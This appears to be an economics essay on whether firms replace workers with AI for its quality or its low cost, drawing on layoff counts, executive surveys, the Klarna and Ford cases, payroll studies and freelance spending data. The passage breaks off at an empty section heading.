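The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. Styles and Miller found that Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, performs better than GPT-4 did in 2024 and costs about a hundredth as much. But the best models have not become cheaper: Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent of tasks at 36 cents each, a little more than GPT-4 Turbo's cost.

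At $30 an hour, even 36 cents pays for only about 43 seconds of work, so errors probably matter more than model prices on tasks like these. Fable 5 costs 34 cents more per task than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and causes about 11 fewer harmful side effects per hundred tasks. A firm using Fable 5 therefore pays about $3 more for each side effect avoided, before counting the extra tasks the model completes. A firm that chooses the cheaper model either thinks each side effect costs it less than $3 or hasn't made the comparison.

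Firms may also respond to a price cut by buying better AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, while the average price buyers paid per unit of text stayed roughly constant. A study that recorded only what firms paid would miss most of the fall in the price of a given quality. Better quality can also lower full cost, because people redo less of the AI's work.

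The most direct evidence on hiring comes from the release of Claude Code 2.0, which greatly expanded what AI agents could do. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured public companies' exposure to agents by how closely their share prices moved with weekly use of AI agents. A company one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73 percent lower growth in job postings over the six months after the release. Exposure to AI use in general predicted no significant change once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents.

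Greater capability was therefore a likely trigger for the slowdown in hiring, but the agents could still do worse work than new hires would. Comparing tasks within these companies would help separate quality from cost, because a new model usually has the same price per unit of text for every task but improves more on some tasks than on others. If companies cut hiring for tasks on which the agents still score below their staff, they are probably choosing the agents for their low cost.

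## What firms say, and when they rehire

Researchers can also ask firms why they replaced people with AI. Managers know what they expected to save and which alternatives they considered, while outsiders have to infer this from prices and hiring. But managers often benefit from giving a particular answer, and some have never checked how good the AI's work is. A firm's later actions, such as rehiring people, can be better evidence than the reason it gave for the cuts.

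| Evidence | Useful for learning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases and interviews | Which work the firm gave to AI, and when | The firm chooses which figures to publish |
| Securities filings | Savings and headcount | They rarely cover the quality of the AI's work |
| Executive surveys | How common a motive or result is | Executives may not know how well AI does a particular task |
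| Layoff notices and counts | When firms cut jobs, and how many | Employers choose which reason to give, if any |
| Reversals | Whether the firm still prefers AI for the work | Firms that are content with worse work don't reverse |

A statement deserves more weight if it could hurt the firm, such as an admission that quality fell after AI replaced staff. Any firm gains by claiming that its AI is as good as the staff it replaced.

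### Why stated reasons can mislead

Investors may prefer to hear that a firm cut jobs because of AI, since that suggests falling costs rather than falling sales. Customer Experience Dive (2025) notes that Klarna introduced its AI agent, laid off workers and paused hiring as it began preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing gave Klarna a reason to advertise its savings, though it doesn't show that the savings weren't real.

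Firms can also use AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. According to an article in Fortune (2025), some layoffs and hiring slowdowns happened because the economy cooled after the post-pandemic hiring boom. A firm that hired too many people during the boom and now blames AI for layoffs may not have replaced anyone with AI.

Other firms cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that 64 percent of the 2,000 chief executives in an IBM survey said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Rebounding* (2026), a Gartner analyst said that more than half of Gartner's enterprise clients had savings targets to meet through AI. Managers with such a target have to find savings whether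 or not AI does the work as well as their staff.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia apparently cut jobs before AI had reduced the work. Illingworth writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026) that the bank cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025 and said an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But it was offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The bank later reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been flawed. Overtime records would have been better evidence of the workload than the bank's announcement.

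Firms may also play down AI's role if they fear a public backlash, so counts based on the reasons they give could be too low as well as too high.

### Counts of AI layoffs

Fortune's Joshua Hong (2026), in *'AI rebounding'*, reports the most widely cited count of job cuts attributed to AI, from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, up from 54,836 in all of 2025. Some of the increase may come from firms mentioning AI more readily. The count also leaves out firms that shrink without layoffs, such as Klarna, which had a policy of not replacing employees who left.

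The timing of a layoff announcement is more useful than the reasons the firm gives. If a firm cuts jobs months before its AI system handles any real work, it is acting on a forecast, and nobody can yet know how the quality of the system's work compares with that of the workers.

### What executives report in surveys

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed senior finance executives at American firms between November 2025 and January 2026. The March version has 748 responses, and the May revision has 734. Executives reported how much AI had changed employment and other outcomes in 2025, and how much they expected it to change them in 2026. They chose from seven answers, ranging from a decrease of more than 10 percent to an increase of more than 10 percent.

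Their answers, weighted to represent the American economy, imply that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs, with a margin of error from 262,000 to 741,000. Firms with at least 500 employees expected a fall of 0.7 percent on average, while smaller firms expected a slight increase. When asked which roles AI would replace, 50 percent of firms said none, 6 percent were unsure and 44 percent named at least one.

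Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries at about the same time, and most firms reported that AI had no effect on headcount. In an October 2025 Gartner survey cited in TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), only 20 percent of 321 customer service leaders had reduced headcount because of AI. All these surveys predate the best models of 2026.

Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to rate changes in the quality of products or services separately from changes in labor cost per worker. On average, the executives reported small gains in quality. They also rated improving products and cutting labor costs as separate motives for investing in AI. But they answered for the whole firm. A company could use AI to design better products while accepting worse replies to its customers, and its average quality might still rise.

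The motives firms report are only weakly informative. Firms that rated better products as a very or extremely important motive expected AI to raise revenue per worker in 2026 by 1.2 percentage points more than other firms did. For firms that gave the same rating to cutting labor costs, the difference was 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.5, so it could easily be zero. Revenue per worker should rise when a firm replaces staff without losing sales, so the small difference could mean that firms focused on labor costs lost quality. More likely, few of them had cut many jobs yet.

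In the survey, 42 percent of firms that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025 considered the technology too immature. These firms probably believed that the loss in quality would outweigh the saving, or didn't know how large the loss would be.

### Two questions for future surveys

None of these surveys seems to include the equal-cost test. Two more questions would come close:

1. Think of the task on which AI has replaced the most paid human work at your company. After any checking and correction, is the finished work much worse, somewhat worse, about the same, somewhat better or much better than the work people did before?
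2. Suppose you were choosing between AI and people for this task again, with no cost to switch. Counting setup, checking and correction, what is the most you would pay for AI, as a percentage of what people cost?

An answer below 100 percent to the second question indicates that the firm is replacing workers with AI because it costs less, and the shortfall measures the quality gap. In the first section's example, a person's reply costs $4. The firm would pay up to $3, or 75 percent of that, for the AI reply worth $5, so the quality gap is the remaining 25 percent, or $1. It would pay up to $4.50, or about 113 percent, for the AI reply worth $6.50.

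The manager responsible for the task should answer the questions, because a finance chief may know how much money the AI saves but not how often it makes errors. Researchers should also compare the first answer with complaints and correction records where they can, since a manager who chose the AI may not want to say it is worse.

### Klarna

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing as much work as 700 full-time agents after one month. According to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected a $40 million improvement in profit that year.

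These figures are evidence of capability-driven substitution if the AI and human agents handled the same kinds of questions. Klarna did not say that it had compared them on that basis, and the AI may have had the easier questions. The 700 figure also depends on unstated assumptions. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would occupy about 2,600 full-time agents handling one chat at a time, so Klarna must have assumed that agents handle several chats at once, or that many of these conversations would have taken a person much less time.

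The savings forecast was accurate. The Information reports that Klarna's share sale filing put the assistant's 2024 savings at $39 million for doing the work of more than 800 people, or somewhat less than $49,000 per agent replaced.

Klarna changed its account of quality much more than its hiring. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that a focus on cost had lowered quality and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. But Ivanova reports that Klarna's new program had only two freelance agents at the time, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41). A spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first" and would not replace other employees who left.

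AI's role kept growing after that. Siemiatkowski told investors late in 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. In February 2026 Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49 percent since the end of 2022 while revenue had grown by 104 percent. The headcount and revenue figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how customer service was doing.

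By November 2026, Klarna was saying it needed people for "complex, sensitive cases". A spokesperson told Hong that it had begun directly hiring a small number of highly skilled agents. This partial reversal suggests that AI was a poor choice for the hardest cases. Klarna may be keeping the assistant for routine questions because it is as good as a person, or because it saves enough money to make up for worse service. Siemiatkowski's admission makes some quality loss likely, but he didn't say which questions it affected. Klarna could find out by sending a random sample of routine chats to people, as the Chinese lender did with overdue loans.

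### Ford

The Ford case is less clear than headlines about rehired engineers suggest, because accounts differ on when about 350 engineers arrived at Ford and where they came from.

| Account | When | What Ford did |
|---|---|---|
| Hong | June 2026 | Hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers |
| Illingworth | June 2026 | Put 350 veterans back on quality work after letting such engineers go |
| SmarterArticles | Over the three years before June 2026 | Hired, promoted or brought back about 350, many of them former employees |

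The third account, from SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), is the most plausible. Illingworth notes that Ford also ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's study of new-car quality that June, for the first time in sixteen years. Engineers who joined in June could not have improved cars that customers had already bought and rated, so Ford probably did most of the hiring earlier and talked about it in June.

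The number of people Ford rehired is also unclear. Promoted engineers had never left, and Illingworth writes elsewhere in his article that only some of the 350 were former employees. So the 350 were not all workers whom Ford had replaced with AI and then took back.

Ford's explanation is more informative. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought AI would produce a high-quality product if given the design requirements. By his account, Ford overestimated AI's quality rather than choosing to accept worse cars for a lower price. Ford kept using AI and told Fortune that it needed both AI and deep technical expertise.

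Weak quality control can cost a firm much more than it saves in wages. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that falling warranty and recall costs were worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, 350 of them cost $70 million, so they could easily be worth hiring even if they account for only part of the improvement. Warranty claims arrive long after a design decision, which may help explain why Ford took years to correct the mistake.

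### Surveys of rehiring

In October 2026, SHL, a company that sells tests for assessing employees, published a survey of what it calls "AI rebounding". The research firm Propeller Insights surveyed 2,036 employed adults online in June and July, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom. Of the American respondents, 19.1 percent said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. The figure was 13 percent in the United Kingdom and 24 percent among workers aged 18 to 24 in both countries.

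The American figure is almost certainly far too high. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19.1 percent would be about 30 million people. Employers attributed only about 176,000 announced job cuts to AI from the start of 2025 through October 2026. Even if the true number were ten times that, it would be less than 2 million. Respondents may have counted a changed role or a short layoff, or answered carelessly.

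SmarterArticles also points out that workers were reporting what they believed or what their employer told them, and that an invitation to return is not a completed rehire. It adds that SHL has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells a way to assess staff before replacing them.

The headline of Hong's article adds to the confusion by describing the figure as nearly 20 percent of American workers *replaced by AI*, when it is a share of all American respondents. To estimate how often firms reverse these replacements, a researcher would also need to know how many of the workers AI replaced were never asked back.

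Employers report reversals too. Hong cites a July 2026 survey by Robert Half, which found that 32 percent of American hiring managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI later reinstated the same or similar roles. This figure has a better denominator than SHL's, but it is a share of managers, so a manager who reinstated one of fifty roles counts as much as one who reinstated all fifty. Robert Half is also a staffing company, so it earns money when firms hire.

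The managers could give more than one reason for reinstating roles. Of these managers, 40 percent cited institutional knowledge, the most common reason, and 38 percent said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. But 39 percent cited increased business demand, which could lead a firm to hire people even if its AI worked perfectly.

People also cite forecasts of rehiring as if they were results. TechSpot reports that Forrester predicted firms would quietly reverse half of layoffs attributed to AI, and that Gartner predicted half of companies that cut customer service jobs would refill them by 2027.

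### What a reversal shows

A firm that returns to human workers because its AI disappointed has misjudged either the quality gap or the AI's full cost. In the first section, the firm that expected a reply worth $5 and got one worth $2.50 misjudged quality. A firm that misjudges cost can lose just as much. If the AI's reply is worth $5 but checking it raises its full cost from $1 to $3.50, the firm nets $1.50, compared with $2 for a person's reply.

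When a firm rehires workers after replacing them with AI, outsiders can't tell from the reversal what it originally intended. It may have believed the AI was as good as its staff, or it may have expected some loss of quality and gotten a larger one. Pilot results and internal plans from before the switch would help show which.

Researchers also have to check whether the new hires are doing the work AI took over. Illingworth treats IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring in the United States as a reversal. But IBM's AI agent still answers 94 percent of employees' personnel questions, so the plan is a reversal only if the new hires take over those questions. Even a firm that prefers people to AI may not restore the quality it had before, since Forrester expects most firms that rehire to use lower-cost offshore labor.

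Reversals undercount cost-driven substitution because a firm that is content with cheap, worse work has no reason to undo it. Imagine 100 firms that replaced staff with AI:

| Result | Firms | Do they rehire? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is at least as good as the staff | 40 | No |
| AI is worse, but the saving exceeds the loss | 45 | No |
| AI is worse, and the loss exceeds the saving | 15 | Yes |

AI lowered quality at 60 of the 100 firms, but only 15 rehired workers, a reversal rate of 15 percent. The other 45 kept the AI because it cost less, so treating every lasting replacement as proof of good AI would misclassify all of them. The 15 firms that rehired had made a mistake, so they don't count as cases of cost-driven substitution.

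Even some of those 15 may never rehire. In SHL's survey, 51 percent of the workers whom employers had asked back wanted a substantial pay increase. Suppose a firm nets $1.50 per reply with AI and used to net $2 with people. A raise that adds 60 cents to the cost of a person's reply would reduce that $2 to $1.40, so the firm would keep the AI. A firm may also wait for a better model instead of rebuilding its team. Researchers who want to count how often AI replaces workers for its low cost therefore need to measure quality at the firms that kept their AI.

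## What payroll and productivity data can show

The best-known studies of AI and employment can't show whether firms replaced workers because AI was as good as they were or because it was cheap. The studies count workers, and some also measure sales, but none compares the quality of the work before and after AI took it over. Productivity data could help if researchers adjusted output for its quality, because better AI should raise productivity more than worse AI at the same cost. Researchers can rarely make that adjustment.

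### The American payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Their August update uses data through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

They found no sign of widespread job loss. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had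 no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more young people left or lost those jobs. Trends in base pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs, though the data leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and stock.

The result depends heavily on whether the researchers account for education. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

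| Adjusted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |

Adjusting for education removes half or more of the gap. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted estimates are closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

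Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. These occupations gained ground early in the pandemic but were roughly back at their earlier position by November 2022, so a simple return to normal doesn't explain the later fall. The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey, where the most exposed group fell behind by 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. Results from the two sources do match closely for professional, information and financial services. The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

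### The check for outsourcing

Firms could also have hired fewer young Americans because they sent the work to lower-paid workers abroad, which would be replacing workers for low cost but without AI. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at occupations that are hard to do from home, which should also be harder to move abroad. Young workers in the occupations in this group that were more exposed to AI still fared worse, so the researchers conclude that outsourcing and remote work are not the sole explanation.

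This check is useful but incomplete. The exposed jobs classified as hard to do from home include bank tellers and receptionists, but they also include bookkeeping clerks, whose work firms sometimes send abroad. In jobs that people can do from home, AI and offshoring could both be reducing hiring, and American payroll data can't separate the two because they don't include the people a firm's vendors employ abroad.

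### Why these results are silent on motive

Even if AI caused the whole decline in hiring, payroll data look the same whether its work is better or worse than a person's.

Exposure scores don't help show whether AI replaces workers for its quality or for its low cost. Under their rubric, raters judged how much a language model could speed up a person's work at equivalent quality. If a firm instead replaces the person with an unsupervised chatbot, the chatbot may be much worse than a person who uses AI. The scores also don't include what AI costs, so an occupation has the same score whether AI saves a firm 10 percent or 90 percent.

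The study's most suggestive result comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic classifies some conversations as "automative" and others as "augmentative". Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both measures and on total use. For workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in automative use was associated with employment growth 9.8 percentage points lower. Augmentative use and total use had no clear association with employment growth in this group. For workers over 40, augmentative use was associated with slightly higher employment.

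"Automation" here describes who does the task, so these data don't show that firms are cutting jobs where AI does the work well. A conversation counts as automative if the user hands over the whole task, or only passes back feedback such as error messages. It counts as augmentative if the user refines the result with Claude, learns something or asks Claude to check existing work. A request to write a reply to an angry customer is automative whether or not the reply calms the customer. A poor first draft can even make a conversation augmentative, because it may lead the user to ask for revisions.

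The age pattern is also ambiguous. Young workers are usually paid less, so replacing them saves less per task. If firms cared only about the saving, they would start with their most expensive staff. Suppose a junior's reply costs $3 and is worth $5.20, a senior's costs $6 and is worth $11, and an AI reply costs $1 and is worth $5. The firm nets $2.20 from the junior, $5 from the senior and $4 from the AI, so it replaces only the junior. Replacing juniors first therefore suggests that the quality gap between AI and human work is smaller for junior work, but AI may still be worse, as it is here by 20 cents a reply. Firms may also cut junior jobs first because not hiring someone is easier than laying someone off.

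### What firms that adopted AI did

Researchers can study the decision to replace workers more directly if they know which firms use AI. ADP removes firms' identities from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states. They found that the relative employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell most where people use Claude most.

Hampole and colleagues measured AI adoption at public companies from 2014 to 2023. They searched online résumés for employees who build AI systems, used a language model to identify what each system was for, and compared those descriptions with the tasks in each occupation. A task counted as exposed to a system if the similarity between their descriptions ranked in the top 5 percent of all pairs. Two people with the same job title can therefore have different exposure if one works at Walmart and the other at JPMorgan Chase.

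Firms asked for fewer of the skills that exposed tasks require. When an occupation's average exposure at a firm was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. The drop was smaller when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend more time on their other tasks.

Growth at the adopting firms offset most of these losses. Firms might adopt AI because they are already doing well, so the researchers compared firms that had historically recruited from different universities. Some of these universities later produced many AI specialists, which made adoption easier for the firms that usually hired their graduates. The researchers found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption raised a firm's employment by 6.8 percentage points over five years. For well-paid, highly exposed occupations, the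 growth slightly outweighed the losses within firms.

The study is good evidence that AI substitutes for people on specific tasks, but not that it does those tasks well. A bank's fraud detection system gets the same exposure score whether it catches more or less fraud than the bank's analysts, because the score is based on the system's description. Most of the adoption data also predate generative AI.

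*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to government records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, accounting and software development. Through December 2024, using chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. The earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1 percent and reported average time savings of 3 percent.

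Denmark has also had a decline in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encourage chatbot use did not drive it. This seriously challenges the idea that AI caused the decline there, at least through 2024. The comparison is imperfect because about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots for work even where their employer didn't encourage it.

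Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, did find a decline in employment at adopting firms. They followed Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. Relative to non-adopters, employment at these firms was 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. The whole decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. As in the American data, firms hired less and wages didn't change.

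The studies may disagree partly because the second runs almost a year longer. Another possible reason is that Bonin and colleagues estimated each firm's trend from only two years, 2021 and 2022. If small adopters were growing unusually fast then, they would fall further below that trend each year even without AI. That early growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because employment at adopting firms fell 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent in others. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the decline.

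Neither Danish study measures the quality gap, but both contain relevant evidence. About half of the firms that had adopted AI in Bonin and colleagues' data said it had not yet been profitable. If these firms also cut hiring, they may be acting on what they expect AI to do rather than on what it does now. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, reviewing AI output and handling ethics and compliance made up 35 percent of the new AI-related work. This work is part of AI's full cost, but it doesn't show up in payroll data when existing staff do it within their normal hours.

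### The productivity test

If two firms cut the same number of jobs and save the same amount, the one with better AI should gain more. Let *V*ₕ and *V*ₐ be the value to the firm of a person's output and the AI's output on a task, and let *C*ₕ and *C*ₐ be their full costs. The value the firm gets per dollar changes from *V*ₕ/*C*ₕ to *V*ₐ/*C*ₐ, so it grows by a factor of

(*C*ₕ / *C*ₐ) × (*V*ₐ / *V*ₕ)

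The first ratio is how many times cheaper the AI is. The second is less than 1 if there is a quality gap and at least 1 otherwise. So the substitution is capability-driven if value per dollar rises by at least the factor by which cost falls, and cost-driven if it rises by less.

In the customer service example, a person's reply is worth $6 and costs $4, and an AI reply costs $1.

| | AI reply worth $5 | AI reply worth $6.50 |
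|---|---|---|
| How many times cheaper AI is | 4 | 4 |
| Growth in replies per dollar | 4 times | 4 times |
| Growth in value per dollar | 3.3 times | 4.3 times |

The test requires knowing the saving as well as the productivity gain, since so-so automation can bring a small gain without any quality gap.

The test also works much better for a single task than for a whole firm. Suppose the firm sends a million replies a year, and its total output, including those replies, is worth $100 million and costs $80 million. Switching to AI cuts its total cost to $77 million. Value per dollar then rises by 2.9 percent with the $5 reply and by 4.4 percent with the $6.50 reply. A researcher would have to detect this 1.5-percentage-point difference while the firm's sales, prices and products were also changing.

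### How worse service can look like a productivity gain

Without a quality adjustment, the test can't distinguish the two cases. In the table, replies per dollar grow fourfold whether the AI is better or worse than the staff. A count of calls answered or claims processed has the same problem.

Sales are a better measure, but until dissatisfied customers leave, the firm has the same sales and lower costs. Statisticians could correct for this by treating worse service at the same price as a price increase. If a phone company still charges $50 a month but its support is worth $1 a month less to customers, the real price has risen by about 2 percent. If the price index leaves out this increase, the company's measured output stays the same.

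Sales per worker are especially misleading. Suppose a firm with 500 employees and $100 million in sales replaces 50 customer service agents with AI. The smaller headcount alone raises sales per worker from $200,000 to $222,000, or 11 percent, whatever the quality of the AI's replies. If poor service then reduces sales by 2 percent, sales per worker are still 9 percent higher than at the start. The measure also excludes what the firm pays for AI. Outsourcing the same 50 jobs to a call center would raise sales per worker just as much, because the vendor's staff aren't on the firm's payroll.

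Some of the work may also move to customers. A customer who spends 20 minutes rephrasing a question for a chatbot is doing unpaid work, and no company records it. A measure of whether the economy became more productive should count all of that time, even if the firm loses no business.

Existing productivity estimates don't show whether AI replaces workers for its quality or for its low cost. Hampole and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption raised revenue growth by 9.7 percentage points over five years and total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) by 7.5 points. These firms probably weren't driving customers away on average. But the gains could have come from better forecasting or pricing, even if AI did worse than people on the tasks where it replaced them.

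In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues estimate from data on more than 12,000 European and American firms that adopting AI raised labor productivity at European firms by 4 percent. They attribute the gain to more capital per worker. Employment did not fall on average, so the estimate is evidence about AI that works alongside staff rather than AI that replaces them. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test productivity because their data on firms' finances stopped in 2022.

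### What each dataset records

No common data source covers jobs, AI use, cost and quality together. Freelance marketplaces come closest, since they can record jobs, prices and client ratings.

| Data | Jobs | AI use | Cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Yes, often by age and occupation | No | Wages | No |
| Job postings | Openings only | Only if the posting mentions AI | Sometimes advertised pay | No |
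| Company spending | No, except payments to contractors | Payments to AI vendors | AI fees, but not staff time for checking | No |
| AI usage logs | No | Yes, by task | Sometimes the price of each request | Rarely, since they don't show what happened to the output |
| Business surveys | Reported changes | Yes | Sometimes | Managers' or workers' opinions |
| Customer satisfaction and complaints | No | Rarely | No | Yes, for work that customers see |

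The most useful step would be to link payroll, AI spending and customer complaints for the same firms. Payroll would show which jobs shrank, spending would show when the firm began paying for AI, and complaints would show whether service got worse. Complaint records often go back years, so they can provide a measure of quality before adoption, which most studies lack. A payroll company could add the other records before it removes firms' names, which would avoid the problem with the ADP data. It may be easier to start in Denmark, where Bonin and colleagues have already linked an official survey of AI use to monthly payroll records.

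Banks would be good to study, because they employ many customer service staff and regulators collect complaints about them. A researcher could compare banks that cut these staff after buying AI with similar banks that bought none. If complaints and customer departures stayed level in both groups, the researcher would have little evidence of a quality gap. If they rose at the banks that bought AI, the researcher could estimate the lost profit and compare it with the saving. The data should separate customer service from other departments.

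Customer complaints won't reveal mistakes in work that customers never see, such as bookkeeping or internal reports. For that work, the best data would come from linking a firm's AI usage logs to its records of corrections. Each log entry would need an identifier that follows the output through the firm, so that a researcher could see who checked the output, how long that took, and whether someone later had to redo it. Firms would also need the same records for work that people did, because an AI error rate of 4 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often the bookkeepers were wrong.

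## A worked case from freelance work

The freelance market is the best place to combine these tests, because researchers can see which jobs clients post, what they offer to pay and, for some companies, what they spend on AI. Replacement should also happen early there. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* notes that a company can let a freelancer's contract lapse without paying severance, and that freelance jobs tend to be well-defined tasks that need little inside knowledge. AI very likely reduced demand for freelance writing and translation, but the evidence doesn't establish whether clients now get work as good as what they used to buy.

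### What companies spent

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied payments by thousands of companies that manage their spending through Ramp, where he works. The data run from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025 and cover companies that were already using freelance marketplaces in early 2022. He compared what they paid seven marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, with what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of the companies' total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

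These totals don't show that AI replaced freelancers. The AI share rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the AI spending must have gone to something other than replacing freelancers. Dollar spending on marketplaces also didn't begin to decline steadily until about the third quarter of 2024, so much of the earlier fall in their share came from growth in other spending.

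To get closer to cause and effect, Stevens sorted companies into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelancers just before ChatGPT's release, then compared the groups using difference-in-differences. By late 2025, the freelance share in the top group had fallen by 15 percentage points relative to the bottom group, and its AI share had risen by 0.8 points. Dividing the AI increase by the freelance decrease gives the rise in AI spending that accompanied each one-dollar drop in freelance spending. Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between his estimates for the top two groups.

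| Figure in the study | AI spending per dollar less on freelancers | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|
| Top group, from the 0.8-point and 15-point effects | $0.05 | 19-fold |
| Top group, as estimated | $0.03 | 33-fold |
| Top group, as summarized in the text | $0.04 to $0.05 | 20- to 25-fold |
| Next group, as estimated | $0.30 | 3.3-fold |

The figures for the top group should match, and rounding explains only part of the difference. The tenfold gap between the two groups is a bigger problem. The next group spent $0.30 more on AI for each dollar it cut from freelance spending, so its 2-point fall in freelance spending implies a 0.6-point rise in AI spending, nearly as much as in the top group. The ratios therefore differ mainly because the top group cut freelance spending much more. This could easily happen if both groups bought AI for general use and the top group also had other reasons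 to cut freelancers.

### Problems with the estimate

Freelance spending might also have fallen because it was returning to normal. Stevens grouped companies by their freelance share in the second quarter of 2022 and then measured how that share changed. Suppose a company usually spends 10 percent of its budget on freelancers but spent 25 percent that quarter because it was building a website. Stevens would put it in a high group, and when the website was finished its share would fall by 15 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. He acknowledges that the top group was spending significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. He adds that the later fall was much larger and lasted.

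More than half of the companies had stopped using the marketplaces by the second quarter of 2025. But many companies hire a freelancer for a single project, and the study doesn't show how many would have stopped over three years in normal times.

The groups are also unclearly defined. Stevens calls them levels of exposure to AI, but they measure reliance on freelancers for any kind of work, including work AI can't do. He describes the top group both as a quartile and as companies that spent at least 75 percent of their money on freelance marketplaces. Very few companies spend that much on freelancers, and those that do may be agencies that resell freelancers' work. If the group is the top quarter of the sample, its companies must still have spent roughly 15 percent or more on freelancers for their share to fall so far. Either way, the three-cent figure is a poor guide to companies in general.

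Finally, the study leaves out much of the cost of AI. It doesn't count payments to Google, Microsoft or other AI vendors, or the cost of engineers and computing for companies that build their own tools. It also can't measure the time employees spend writing instructions and fixing the results. Some companies may have kept their freelancers and started paying them directly, which would look like replacement in these data.

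### How much quality companies could have given up

If the study captured full cost, a company saved 97 cents for each dollar it stopped spending on freelancers in the top group, and 70 cents in the next group. It would gain from the switch as long as the loss in quality was worth less than these savings.

Suppose a company pays a freelancer $100 for an article worth $150 to it. If an AI article costs $3, the company gains by switching as long as the AI article is worth more than $53. If the AI article costs $30, it has to be worth more than $80. The spending data could therefore reflect AI articles that are either much worse or better than the freelancer's.

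Staff time narrows this range quickly. If an employee who costs $50 an hour spends an hour on the AI article, its cost rises from $3 to $53, and it has to be worth more than $103 to justify switching. If the employee spends nearly two hours, AI costs as much as the freelancer, and the company should switch only if the AI article is at least as good. Data on how long employees spent would therefore be more useful for judging quality than a better estimate of what companies paid for AI. Stevens says he cannot determine the mechanism behind the substitution.

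### Which jobs disappeared

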